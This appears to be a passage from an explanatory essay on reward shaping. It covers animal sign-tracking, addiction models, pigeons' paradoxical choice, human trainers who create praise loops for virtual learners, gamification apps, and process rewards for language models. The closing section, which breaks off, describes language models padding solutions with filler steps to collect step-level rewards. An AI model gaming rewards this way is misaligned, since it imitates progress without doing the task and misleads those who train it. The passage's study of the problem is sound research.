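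Going to the cup is goal-tracking, and going to the lever is sign-tracking. Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014) recount in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* that Flagel and colleagues classed the 30% of rats that engaged most with the lever as sign-trackers and the 30% that engaged least as goal-trackers. The rest did some of both. The two groups developed their habits at the same rate, so sign-trackers don't seem to be slow learners. In a separate test, poking one hole made the lever appear for two seconds, with no food. Both groups preferred this hole to one that did nothing, but sign-trackers poked it more.

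One explanation is that sign-trackers get extra reward from the lever itself, and this reward is never subtracted later. The other is a Pavlovian response bias, in which the lever triggers approach directly without giving the rat any extra reward. Behavior alone may not distinguish the two. Suppose the corridor has its direct road to the food, worth 10, but the learner takes the route through Light, worth 9. Either a flat bonus of 2 at Light or a built-in tendency to step towards lights would produce this behavior.

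### A surge that learning can't cancel

Drugs are the clearest candidate for a reward that is never taken back. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, started from the idea that dopamine carries the prediction error. With food, the learner's estimate rises until it cancels the error, and learning stops. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, and Redish assumed that no forecast could cancel this part. He added a dopamine surge, *D*, and made it the smallest error that taking the drug can produce:

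δ = the larger of [*r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*) + *D*] and *D*

Suppose the food in the original corridor is a drug with an ordinary reward of 10 and a surge of 1, and the learner corrects by the full error. The first dose gives an error of 11, which raises the estimate for Light to 11. On the second dose, the part in brackets is 10 − 11 + 1 = 0, but the error can't be less than 1, so the estimate rises to 12. It rises by 1 with each further dose and reaches 110 after a hundred doses. The estimate for Start also rises, following the estimate for Light.

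If the designer instead added a flat bonus of 1 for the same move, the estimate would settle at 11, the correct total of the two rewards. A cue reward like this gives the learner a new objective, which it can pursue efficiently, while Redish's surge makes its estimates more and more wrong. But both fail as potential-based shaping because every dose adds something that no later step subtracts, so the additions don't telescope.

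In Redish's simulations, the drug had a reward of 1 and a surge of 0.025. The learner didn't always choose the drug, and its choice depended on the size of the alternative reward and how often it had already taken the drug. Raising the cost reduced drug-taking, but only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. Redish thought it highly unlikely that real values grow without limit. In another version of the model, each dose weakened the effect of all rewards and surges by 1%. This kept the values finite, and the model behaved similarly.

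The model also predicts that the effect psychologists call blocking will not occur when the reward is cocaine. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone. The rat usually learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. If the reward is cocaine instead, the surge should produce an error every time, so the rat should learn about the light as well.

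Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this and found that blocking occurs with cocaine. This is strong evidence that forecasts can cancel at least part of the surge, though they might not cancel all of it. A failure of blocking would have been harder to interpret, because blocking can fail for levers even without a drug. Rats that have learned that a sound predicts food still learn to press a lever that later accompanies the sound.

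Redish also cites a finding that trained rats release dopamine in response to both a signal for cocaine and the cocaine itself, as his model predicts. But cocaine would raise dopamine chemically whether or not the brain treated the rise as a prediction error, so the finding only weakly supports his model.

The surge is a poor explanation for sign-tracking in particular. Kearns and Weiss (2004), in *Sign-tracking (autoshaping) in rats*, found strong sign-tracking to a lever paired with food, but in the same experiment rats didn't approach a lever paired with cocaine at any of three doses.

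Recordings from sign-trackers also look more like ordinary learning. Lesaint and colleagues describe how the dopamine burst in these rats moves from the pellet to the lever during training, while goal-trackers keep small responses to both. Gillis and Morrison (2019), in *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, recorded neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, and found that reward-related activity fell markedly over training only in sign-trackers. So the rats most drawn to the lever are also those whose brains appear to subtract the predicted reward from the actual one when the food arrives. The lever could still bring an extra reward that doesn't affect the response to food, but these recordings give no particular reason to think it does.

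### Pigeons that give up food for good news

The case for uncancelled reward is stronger in pigeons. *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* describes a task in which a hungry pigeon chooses between two options, each followed immediately by a ten-second signal. One option gives food 20% of the time, and its signals show whether food is coming. The other gives food 50% of the time, but its signals don't predict the outcome. Pigeons prefer the informative option, as do starlings and sometimes rats.

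Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, first gave pigeons two options that each produced food 50% of the time. The pigeons strongly preferred the informative option, and still preferred it when the experimenters cut its rate of food to 25% and then to 12.5%, a quarter of the other option's rate.

This happens even though pigeons can learn the odds. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, the birds' choices generally followed the rates of food without informative signals. With the signals, they earned an average of 51.2 rewards over the last five sessions, compared with 91.5 without them.

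The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* suggests that unpredictable rewards may act like a drug, with an effect similar to Redish's surge, because the prediction error never falls to zero. But errors can continue forever and still cancel on average, as the good and bad news do in the observing-response example. If food is worth 10 and comes 20% of the time, the errors are +8 and −2, and their average is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0. If we ignore the delay, the estimate for the informative option stays at 2, so the pigeon should choose the other option, which is worth 5.

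The sum changes if bad news counts for less. *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* notes that most explanations have the pigeon ignoring the signal for no food. Suppose the pigeon multiplies the error from this signal by a weight *k*. If food comes with probability *p*, the estimate settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

*p*(10 − *V*) = (1 − *p*)*kV*

| Weight of bad news, *k* | Informative option, food on 20% of trials | Informative option, food on 12.5% of trials | Uninformative option, food on 50% of trials |
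|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

With food on 12.5% of trials, the pigeon prefers the informative option only if *k* is below about 0.14. If it ignores bad news completely, its choice doesn't depend on the rate of food, which fits the persistent preference that Smith and colleagues found.

The pigeon has to neglect the bad signal in particular. A general tendency to learn less from disappointment wouldn't be enough, because it would also apply when food failed to arrive after an uninformative signal. The pigeon would then overvalue both options, but it would still value the uninformative one more for any *k* above zero.

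If this is the right explanation, the good signal's boost works much like a flat bonus, because the bad signal doesn't offset enough of it. Direct attraction to the good signal is a less natural explanation, since the pigeon chooses before that signal appears. But the target it pecks to make its choice may itself have become attractive.

The effect may not extend to every species or setting. In *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors*, adults' choices depended more on the rewards they had received than on how well the signals predicted those rewards.

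### Can a forecast move the animal directly?

A model of sign-tracking doesn't need an extra reward. *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking* (Kaveri and Nakahara, 2014) uses the term "cue-evoked reward" for the memory of food that the lever brings to mind, not for an extra reward. This memory supports goal-tracking.

In the model, the animal's forecast is the sum of a sign component, which comes from the lever itself, and a goal component, which comes from the memory of food. If the sign component is larger, the animal is more likely to approach the lever. With the model's settings, an animal with a sign component of 0.6 and a goal component of 0.1 would approach the lever about 92% of the time, even though doing so earns nothing.

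Kaveri and Nakahara simulated both kinds of rat by changing two learning rates. The sign-trackers learned quickly from prediction errors and slowly from the pairing of lever and food, and the goal-trackers did the reverse. The simulated goal-trackers never fully learned to predict the food, so they kept having prediction errors at both the lever and the pellet. These errors resembled the dopamine responses in real goal-trackers.

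Lesaint and colleagues' model also has food as its only reward. It combines two learning systems. One learns how the task works and plans ahead, so it finds that going straight to the food cup is best. The other stores a value for each object, such as the lever or the cup, and updates the value of whichever object the rat's action is aimed at. Each possible action then gets a score:

score = (1 − ω) × advantage + ω × value of the object

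The advantage compares an action with the best one available, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. ω is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from rat to rat. The rat usually takes the action with the highest score.

The lever gets a higher object value than the cup because it appears only before food. The cup is always there, and its value falls when the rat checks it between trials and finds it empty. Suppose the lever has a value of 8 and the cup 5, and that going to the lever first is worse by 0.9 because it delays the meal.

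| Action | Advantage | Value of the object | Score if ω = 0.1 | Score if ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cup | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Go to the lever | −0.9 | 8 | −0.01 | 3.55 |

The first rat is a goal-tracker and the second is a sign-tracker, though both have the same values and face the same rewards. Lesaint and colleagues call the object values "bonuses", but add these values to an action's score, not to the rat's reward. This resembles policy-invariant explicit shaping, where advice affects only the learner's choices, except that the weight on the advice falls to zero over time, while ω stays fixed.

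This explanation depends on storing values by object. When Lesaint and colleagues instead combined the planner with an ordinary learner that keeps a value for each action in each complete situation, both systems favored the cup, so changing the balance between them made no difference.

The model also fits an experiment with flupentixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. Flagel and colleagues gave it to rats before each of seven training sessions, and neither sign-trackers nor goal-trackers showed their usual behavior. In an eighth session without the drug, goal-trackers behaved like rats that had never received it, but sign-trackers behaved as if training had just begun. In the model, only the object values depend on prediction errors, so the planner can still learn while the drug blocks those errors.

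### A test with longer waits

If empty visits lower the cup's value, a shorter interval between trials should keep that value higher by leaving less time for them. Suppose the cup in the example above then has a value of 7.5. The rat with ω = 0.5 gives the cup a score of 3.75 and the lever 3.55, so it becomes a goal-tracker. Lesaint and colleagues predicted this shift, along with a smaller dopamine response to the pellet, since food in a highly valued cup is less surprising.

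*Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval* (Lee, Gentry and colleagues, 2018) tested both predictions over ten days of training, with 25 trials a day.

| Measure | 60 seconds between trials (7 rats) | 120 seconds between trials (12 rats) |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the empty cup per interval | 6.8 seconds | 15.1 seconds |
| Behavior when the lever appears | Cup first, lever later | Mostly lever |
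| Dopamine at the lever | Raised | Raised further |
| Dopamine at the food | No clear rise | Raised |

In both groups, dopamine release at the food was higher in sessions when rats had spent longer in the empty cup. The relationship was weak, accounting for 12% of the variation with long intervals and 8% with short ones, but in the direction the model predicted.

After the first few days, rats with short intervals typically visited the cup for about two seconds and then moved to the lever. Over the whole eight seconds, they had no clear preference between the two. The model can't explain the switch because it allows only one choice when the lever appears. It also didn't predict that longer intervals would raise dopamine at the lever.

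The main dopamine comparison treated 180 sessions from 19 rats as separate observations. When Lee and colleagues averaged each rat's sessions before comparing them, the differences remained but would be significant only in a one-sided test (*t* = 1.87 at the lever and 1.83 at the food, with 17 degrees of freedom).

Longer intervals might also have changed how fast the groups learned, not just the number of empty visits. Burke and colleagues found that mice learn from fewer pairings when rewards are farther apart. Lee and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because rats with short intervals made more early visits to the cup, which also shows that they expected food. They suggest changing how often rats visit the cup without changing the interval. Lesaint and colleagues had already proposed removing the cup between trials, which should make the remaining dopamine response to food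 disappear.

In *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019) point out that the effect of the interval comes entirely from the object values. A simulated rat with no planner shows it too, so the result isn't strong evidence that rats combine two systems. The result also doesn't rule out an extra reward from the lever. If the larger dopamine response after a long wait acted as reward, it could also produce more sign-tracking.

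### When the food becomes unpleasant

Another way to investigate sign-tracking is to make the food worthless and see whether the rat still wants the cue. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats with a lever that signaled sugar water. They then gave half the rats sugar water followed by an injection that made them ill. The other half got the same injections, but not after sugar water. Finally, they brought back the lever without sugar water. The rats hadn't tasted sugar water together with the lever since the illness, so a difference between the groups had to come from the rats combining what they remembered about the lever and about the sugar water.

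The first group now drank very little sugar water, and many rats drank none. Yet these rats pressed the lever more than before. Their visits to the cup tended to fall, though not quite significantly. Nearly all the change came from the rats that had preferred the cup, while sign-trackers pressed about as much as before.

Few of these rats were strong sign-trackers. Morrison and colleagues divided the sample in half, and some rats in the sign-tracking half would have counted as goal-trackers in other studies. These rats also kept visiting the cup after the sugar water had become unpleasant. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the cup itself may have become attractive, so we can't tell which process is responsible from where a rat goes.

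Other studies disagree about whether sign-tracking resists devaluation. Cinotti and colleagues cite two that support Morrison and colleagues' result and one, by Derman and colleagues, that contests it. In an older study, Cleland and Davey used two levers and two rewards, and repeatedly switched which lever went with which reward. Their rats pressed less when the reward lost its value, perhaps because the switching forced them to keep track of which reward was coming.

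The drop in goal-tracking supports Lesaint and colleagues' planner over Kaveri and Nakahara's model, in which goal-tracking also depends on values learned from prediction errors. Kaveri and Nakahara had proposed using devaluation to compare the two accounts. But the result doesn't show whether sign-trackers are pursuing reward. They may be relying on an outdated prediction, like the rats that Rigoli discusses, or the lever may simply trigger the response.

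### Correct values and poor choices

If a cue captures an animal because it adds reward that is never taken back, then according to the shaping theorem that unreturned reward is the fault, and it may be fixable by subtracting the same reward when the animal leaves the cue. The theorem assumes nothing about how a learner turns values into actions, so it doesn't protect against a response bias.

Suppose that, in the corridor with a direct road, the designer adds no cue reward but builds the learner to add 2 to the score of any step towards a light. The learner correctly values the direct road at 10 and the route through Light at 9, but it takes the route through Light because the added 2 raises that route's score to 11. More training won't change this choice, because the learned values are already correct.

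Potential-based shaping can't remove the bias by changing the values, because it keeps the difference in value between the two routes at 1, and a pull of 2 always outweighs that. A designer who checked the rewards would find nothing wrong with them.

The problem gets worse if the pull depends on how much the learner values the cue, as in Lesaint and colleagues' model. Suppose the pull is a fifth of the learner's value for Light. A potential at Light lowers that value by the size of the potential, as in the earlier proofs, so it also weakens the pull.

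| Potential of Light | Learner's value for Light | Pull towards Light | Score through Light | Score for the direct road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 | 10.4 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 9.8 | 10 |

According to the theorem, none of the four potentials changes the best policy, which is always to take the direct road. But the learner takes that road only with the last potential. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting estimates doesn't cover this learner either, because its choices depend on the value of Light itself, not only on the differences between action values.

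### Telling the two apart

To distinguish extra reward from a response bias, an experimenter has to separate getting the cue from approaching it. For example, a rat could press a bar at one end of the cage to make a lever appear behind glass at the other end. The rat should also have enough time to correct any outdated forecast through experience.

| Observation | If the cue gives uncancelled reward | If the cue only triggers a response |
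|---|---|---|
| The animal can produce the cue but never approach it, and no food follows | It keeps working for the cue | It stops once its forecast falls |
| Two routes take equally long, and the one with less food has a cue out of reach | It may keep choosing the cue | It chooses the route with more food |
| Prediction errors over a whole trial, after training and with discounting | They add up to more than the forecasts and food can explain | Forecasts and food explain the total |
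| The experimenter prevents approach but leaves the cue and the food unchanged | The preference for getting the cue remains | The poor choices disappear |

The nose-poke test comes close to the first row, but it doesn't settle the question. The rats could touch the lever when it appeared, and their earlier training had taught them to expect food, an expectation that would take time to fade. Lesaint and colleagues predict that the poking will decline if the lever keeps appearing without food. If the rats kept poking after the expectation had faded, that would be much better evidence of an extra reward.

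A drug experiment gives some support to the response bias. Saunders and colleagues injected flupentixol into the core of the nucleus accumbens after rats had finished training. Sign-tracking fell, while goal-tracking hardly changed. Lesaint and colleagues note that engagement with the lever dropped on the first trial. Their model can't reproduce this because they assumed the injection affected only learning, so the simulated rats needed new experience before their behavior changed. The immediate drop suggests that dopamine also helps produce the response itself. A rat that approached the lever only because of past rewards there should have kept approaching until it found that the reward had shrunk.

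## What happens when people give or receive the rewards?

Most people reward a learner without writing a reward function, for example by praising a child or giving a dog a treat when it does something right. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether this kind of feedback contains positive cycles, like the one that kept the simulated bicycle circling.

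### Training a virtual dog

In one experiment, 39 people were asked online to teach virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping in the garden. On a three-by-three grid of tiles, the path ran up the left side and along the top to the house in the upper right corner, and the other four tiles were garden. Each person watched 24 single steps, each by a different dog, which together covered every possible move. After each step, the person chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1).

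Suppose someone praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one. A dog can walk up the path, turn off into the garden just before the house, and return to where it started. This lap takes six steps. The dog gets a scolding for two of them, in the garden, and praise for the other four, including the step back out onto the path:

4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1

A dog that wanted as much praise as possible would keep walking laps, because entering the house ends the day. If we ignore discounting, the person could remove the net gain from each lap by giving a shock instead of a scolding for each of the two garden steps.

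The real feedback was even more generous. The lap earned an average of 1.20, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total. Thirty-five of them also thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all, so they didn't think that dogs live only in the moment.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues analyzed these responses further and added new experiments. About two-fifths of participants had praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another two-fifths had praised any step along the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could earn praise by pacing back and forth. Most of this second group had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so they hadn't forgotten the goal.

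Mixing verbal responses (scolding and praise) with physical ones (shocks and biscuits) on one scale might have confused people. Ho and colleagues therefore gave 40 new people a scale with only physical responses and another 40 a scale with only verbal ones. Separating the responses made little difference, since 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group produced positive cycles.

### What happens when the dog improves?

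Skinner's trainer stops rewarding a step once the animal takes it readily, which would also break these loops. To test whether ordinary people do this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog over eight simulated days. They fixed the dog's moves in advance so that it seemed to learn and then behaved perfectly for two days. On the last day it walked the six-step lap. People had lowered their rewards slightly by then, but the lap still earned 0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total reward.

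In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before walking the lap. The average total fell to 0.19, which Ho and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. So people do gradually withdraw rewards, though they were still giving about 0.43 for each correct step along the path after the dog had "learned" the task. A dog that really wanted praise might have started walking laps before its trainer cut back.

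The last experiments used virtual learners that did respond to feedback. Each of the three versions involved 180 people. Two versions used dogs, and the third used a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Some learners tried to maximize total feedback, while others treated each response as evidence about what the teacher wanted.

People taught all the learners to stay on the path. But they had much less success getting the reward maximizers to finish the task, because these learners paced along the path collecting praise. The teachers didn't cut the rewards for intermediate steps any faster for the maximizers than for the other learners. In one version with dogs, they gave slightly more of these rewards to the maximizers that planned ahead, which were among the best at exploiting them.

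Ho and colleagues also simulated a teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished steps backward or into the garden. This teacher succeeded with every learner, so the task itself wasn't too hard for reward maximizers.

### Reward as a message

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward mainly to communicate. When people praise a step, they mean that it was correct and expect the learner to work out the rest.

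A learner that reads praise this way has no reason to go around in circles. Suppose the learner in our corridor is at Light and thinks the teacher is equally likely to want it to go on to Food or to turn back. It assumes that teachers praise a correct move 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. If it goes on to Food and gets praise, the probability that this was the right move becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

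Praising the same move a second time raises it to about 0.99, and further praise adds almost nothing. Praise for arriving at Light also gives no reason to turn back, because it only confirms that going from Start to Light was correct.

The loops alone are weak evidence for this interpretation, because researchers who understand reinforcement learning have made the same mistake without trying to send their programs a message. Stronger evidence is that people kept rewarding the path while the learner visibly exploited them, though they may not have understood why it was pacing. Ho and colleagues also accept that praise can't be an arbitrary signal. It means "correct" partly because it is pleasant, so people may use it as both a message and a reward.

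Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval but imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss, which supports the idea that the message matters. Experiments with virtual learners can't show whether real dogs and children interpret feedback as these teachers intend.

### Programs that learn from praise

Engineers ran into the same loops when they let people train programs. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call them "positive circuits" and attribute them to people's general tendency to be generous with reward. In two earlier studies, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward in total. Those 45 included eight people whose programs played Tetris too badly to clear ten lines in a game.

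Knox and Stone used records of 19 people training a program on Mountain Car to model each person's feedback. They then had new programs maximize the modeled feedback with different discount factors (γ). All 19 programs ended up failing to reach the top of the hill in time with γ at 1, and 18 failed with γ at 0.99. For every trainer, the program with γ at 1 received more modeled praise per run than the program with γ at 0, which counted only the next reward.

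The original trainers had worked with a program that maximized only immediate feedback, so their habits may have suited that kind of learner. In a second experiment, 42 people each trained a learner on a small maze, with γ fixed beforehand at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success again fell as γ rose. Learners with γ at 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than those with γ at 0.9 (*p* = 0.03) or 1 (*p* = 0.0006). At the end, the feedback from 35 of the 42 people contained at least one positive cycle. Trainers adapted to some extent, as most of those with the most far-sighted learners gave more punishment than praise. But half of all the trainers who gave more punishment than praise still created a positive cycle.

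The corridor shows why short-sightedness helps. When γ was 0.9, a flat bonus of 3 at Light made it best never to eat. By the threshold formula, the same bonus is harmless if γ is below about 0.86. With γ at 0, the learner at Light compares 10 for eating with 0 for turning back, because it ignores the praise it could collect after turning back.

The drawback of setting γ to 0 is that the trainer has to do the planning. A learner at Start gives no weight to food two moves away, so it needs a reward for each correct move. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes this as forcing the trainer to micromanage. Such a learner picks up the trainer's route without learning the reason for it.

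They showed the drawback by blocking the best route through the maze after training. Among learners that had mastered the original route, 9 of the 19 with γ at 0.99 found another way to the goal, but none with γ below 0.9 did.

Those far-sighted learners succeeded because Knox and Stone had changed what happened at the goal. A learner that reached it went immediately back to the start instead of ending the run. It counted the rewards that followed as consequences of finishing, so finishing no longer meant losing future praise.

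In the corridor, this change would make a flat bonus of any size at Light harmless. Going back and forth takes two moves and gives 3. Eating, returning to Start and walking to Light also takes two moves, but gives 10 + 3. More generally, a trainer does no harm by adding the same amount to every step of a task that never ends, because this is potential-based shaping.

Uneven generosity can still be a problem. If the food were 20 moves beyond Light, a far-sighted learner would get 1.5 per move by going back and forth and about 0.6 by eating, so it would stay near Light. The learner also has to plan well. When Knox and Stone used a planner that mostly updated its estimates for nearby states, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect the learner rated places where it had already received praise above unexplored ones, whose estimates were still zero.

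### Points for people who put things off

People can also receive shaping rewards. Gamification uses elements of games, such as points and levels, to motivate people in ordinary life. Lieder and Griffiths (2016) connect it to reward shaping in *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*. They want to give points so that the action that is best in the long run also looks best right now.

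An obvious way to do this is to use the optimal values as the potential. In the corridor, this made the correct moves earn 0 and the wrong move lose 1.9 immediately. Suppose someone has to write a report that takes two hours. Each hour of writing feels like a loss of 5, and a payment worth 30 arrives in the hour after the report is finished. They can instead spend any hour watching videos, which is worth 1 and leaves the report as it was. With γ at 0.9 per hour, the finished report has a value of 30, the half-finished report 22, and the unstarted report 14.8.

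| Choice | Immediate effect | Points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the first half | −5 | 0.9 × 22 − 14.8 = 5 | 0 |
| Watch videos before starting | 1 | 0.9 × 14.8 − 14.8 = −1.48 | −0.48 |
| Write the second half | −5 | 0.9 × 30 − 22 = 5 | 0 |
| Watch videos halfway through | 1 | 0.9 × 22 − 22 = −2.2 | −1.2 |

The points would lead someone who thought only about the next hour to write the report instead of watching videos forever. The formula also deducts 30 points when the payment arrives, but by then the person has no choices left to make.

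The sums give a point the same weight as a unit of effort. Someone who thought only about the next hour and cared half as much about points as about effort would value the first hour of writing at −5 + 2.5 = −2.5 and the videos at 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, and would still watch the videos. The points have to matter at least 93% as much as the effort to change this person's choice. If they matter less, they don't help, but they do no harm.

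Designers more often set points by simple rules, such as a fixed number for each step towards a goal. Such a rule can make a harmful shortcut look attractive, because it rewards speed without penalizing the damage done on the way. Points based on a potential can't favor the shortcut, because the intermediate potentials cancel when the points are added up.

Lieder and Griffiths tested their method in two behavioral experiments. In the first, their incentives led people to make better and less short-sighted decisions. They also avoided a problem with less principled incentives, which could encourage people to rush towards a goal in a way that did more harm than good. This comparison is the most relevant evidence, because any reward might get people to work harder, but only a well-designed one should improve their choices when hurrying is a mistake. In the second experiment, Lieder and Griffiths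 found that points and badges could deliver the incentives effectively.

The group then applied the approach to everyday work. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Digital Companions for Goal-Setting, Goal-Achievement, and Self-Improvement* describes an app that calculates points for the tasks on a to-do list. It also reports promising first results on procrastination. In four increasingly realistic experiments published in 2019, the approach helped people decide better and faster, procrastinate less and finish on time. But the points also show people which task the program rates most valuable, so they could help even someone who has no interest in collecting them, much as praise helps a learner that interprets it as a message.

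### Forty days of drinking water

Information is a less likely explanation when people already know what they should do. Lieder, Chen and colleagues built a chatbot to help people form a habit of drinking water before meals (*Gamification of Behavior Change*, 2024).

They represent the habit's strength as a number *s* between 0 and 1. Drinking raises it to *s* + α(1 − *s*), and forgetting lowers it to *s*(1 − α), where α sets how fast habits form. Drinking also takes an effort of 1 − *s*, which shrinks as the habit grows. Drinking once more saves 1 − *s* of future effort. If we treat the number of remaining repetitions as continuous, forgetting adds about *s*. The chatbot multiplies these amounts by a maximum number of points and rounds them. With α at 0.1 and a maximum of 13, the points are roughly as follows.

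| Strength of habit | Points for drinking | Points for forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | −4 |
| 0.6 | 5 | −8 |
| 0.8 | 3 | −10 |

Before rounding, these points are differences in a potential equal to 130*s*, without discounting. Someone who builds the habit from nothing to a strength of 0.9 therefore earns about 117 points in total, however many times they lapse, and gains nothing by forgetting on purpose to earn the points back.

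The 40-day trial compared 43 people who used the full chatbot, 48 who used the same chatbot with verbal feedback but no points, and 51 who got neither feedback nor reminders. The first group reported the behavior an average of 14.7 times while the chatbot was running. The rates in the other two groups were about 20% and 22% lower, and both differences were statistically significant.

The points had no detectable effect on the habit itself. People rated its strength in a questionnaire, and their ratings rose by similar amounts in all three groups. After the chatbot stopped, the people who had received points drank water before meals about as often as everyone else.

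This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the model predicts a small difference that a trial with around 50 people per group could easily miss. Ignoring lapses, 14.7 repetitions would raise the habit from 0 to 0.79, while 20% fewer would raise it to 0.71. The result is still disappointing for anyone hoping for a lasting change. The trial also can't show that the careful calculation of points was worthwhile, because no group received points set by a simpler rule. Lieder and colleagues cite a study which found that the point system of Habitica, a popular habit app, was harmful, so the choice of rule may matter a great deal.

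### Do people fit the theorem?

The shaping theorem assumes a learner with a fixed discount factor, but people tend to give extra weight to immediate rewards. A simple model of this multiplies every reward after the present step by an additional factor, β, between 0 and 1.

For such a person, the first shaping reward counts in full and the later ones count less. The later ones telescope as usual, to −γΦ(*s*₁), where *s*₁ is the next state. If the potential is zero at the end, the total is

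[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] − βγΦ(*s*₁) = (1 − β)γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)

The first term disappears only if β is 1. Otherwise it depends on the next state, which the person can choose, so the points can change which action the person prefers.

If the potential is accurate, this is what the person needs. Suppose β is 0.5 and the person expects to work on the report without further delay after this hour. The table leaves out −Φ(*s*₀), which is the same for both choices.

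| Choice | Worth without points | Added by points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the report | −5 + 0.5 × 19.8 = 4.9 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Watch videos first | 1 + 0.5 × 13.32 = 7.66 | 6.66 | 14.32 |

The points make up for the half of the future reward that the person neglects, so the totals are the same as for someone with no bias towards the present. But the theorem no longer guarantees that a bad potential will leave this person's choices unchanged. If the designer wrongly valued the half-finished report at 12 instead of 22, starting it would be worth only 10.3 to this person, who would choose the videos. An unbiased person would still start the report. Such point systems are therefore most useful to people the theorem doesn't cover, and the accuracy of the potential matters much more for them.

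People may also come to value the points for their own sake. For an unbiased person, this leaves optimal behavior unchanged as long as gains and losses count equally, because it only multiplies the potential by a constant. But if people enjoy earning points and ignore losing them, as pigeons seem to ignore bad news, a user could tick off a task, untick it and tick it again, and each new tick would act as a flat bonus.

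Another worry is that points replace a person's own reasons for doing something. Ho and colleagues cite research in which rewards that people saw as controlling reduced their interest in an activity, while rewards that showed them they were doing well increased it. Lieder and colleagues cite studies in which points made people do something more often without changing their own motivation, but accept that points can sometimes undermine it. In their trial on drinking water, people who lost their points at the end didn't fall detectably below the other groups. This is mildly reassuring, but most people don't drink water out of deep interest, so there may have been little motivation to lose.

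Lieder and colleagues answer the broader objection by saying that their method doesn't require people to be rational. They expect some users to build a habit only because the immediate points motivate them more than they should, and they see no conflict with theories that give thought a larger role in motivation. This is a good answer if the points reward the right behavior, but the chatbot gave points for reports of drinking water and couldn't check them. Someone who wanted the points could have earned them without drinking anything, so the higher counts in that group may include some false reports.

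## Does the rule help when language models are rewarded for intermediate steps?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To improve its reasoning, developers give it problems with checkable answers and reward it when it answers correctly. The reward comes only after the last token, like the food at the end of a long corridor.

Late rewards are especially wasteful in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets credit for how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TEV* that if a model solves a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸). At a 1% success rate, this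 rises to 92%. Rewarding intermediate steps is one way to help the model learn from failed attempts.

### States and steps in text

For a written solution, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and an action adds the next step. For an agent that uses tools, the state also includes what the tools have returned and any files the agent has changed. A natural potential is the chance of finishing correctly from that state. This is easy to estimate for text, because a developer can stop a solution partway, let the model finish it several times, and count the correct answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that this method isn't practical for robots, which can't restart from a chosen state.

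The shaping theorem still holds when language models are rewarded for intermediate steps. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) allows the potential to depend on the whole history, under the usual conditions on discounting and how episodes end. In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) prove an undiscounted version for a controller that decides when an agent should retrieve information, draft, check, revise or submit. They also prove that a bonus for an action such as checking, like the bonus for pushing a door open, can change which policy is best, so they trained their controller on the final score alone.

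Unlike in the corridor, the model can never return to an earlier state, because text only gets longer, so there is no literal positive cycle. But the model can keep adding useless steps that leave it as close to the answer as before.

### Solutions full of filler

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small model on math problems and used a second model to score each step between 0 and 1. To train the scoring model, they had a language model finish each partial solution eight times, and labeled its last step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer.

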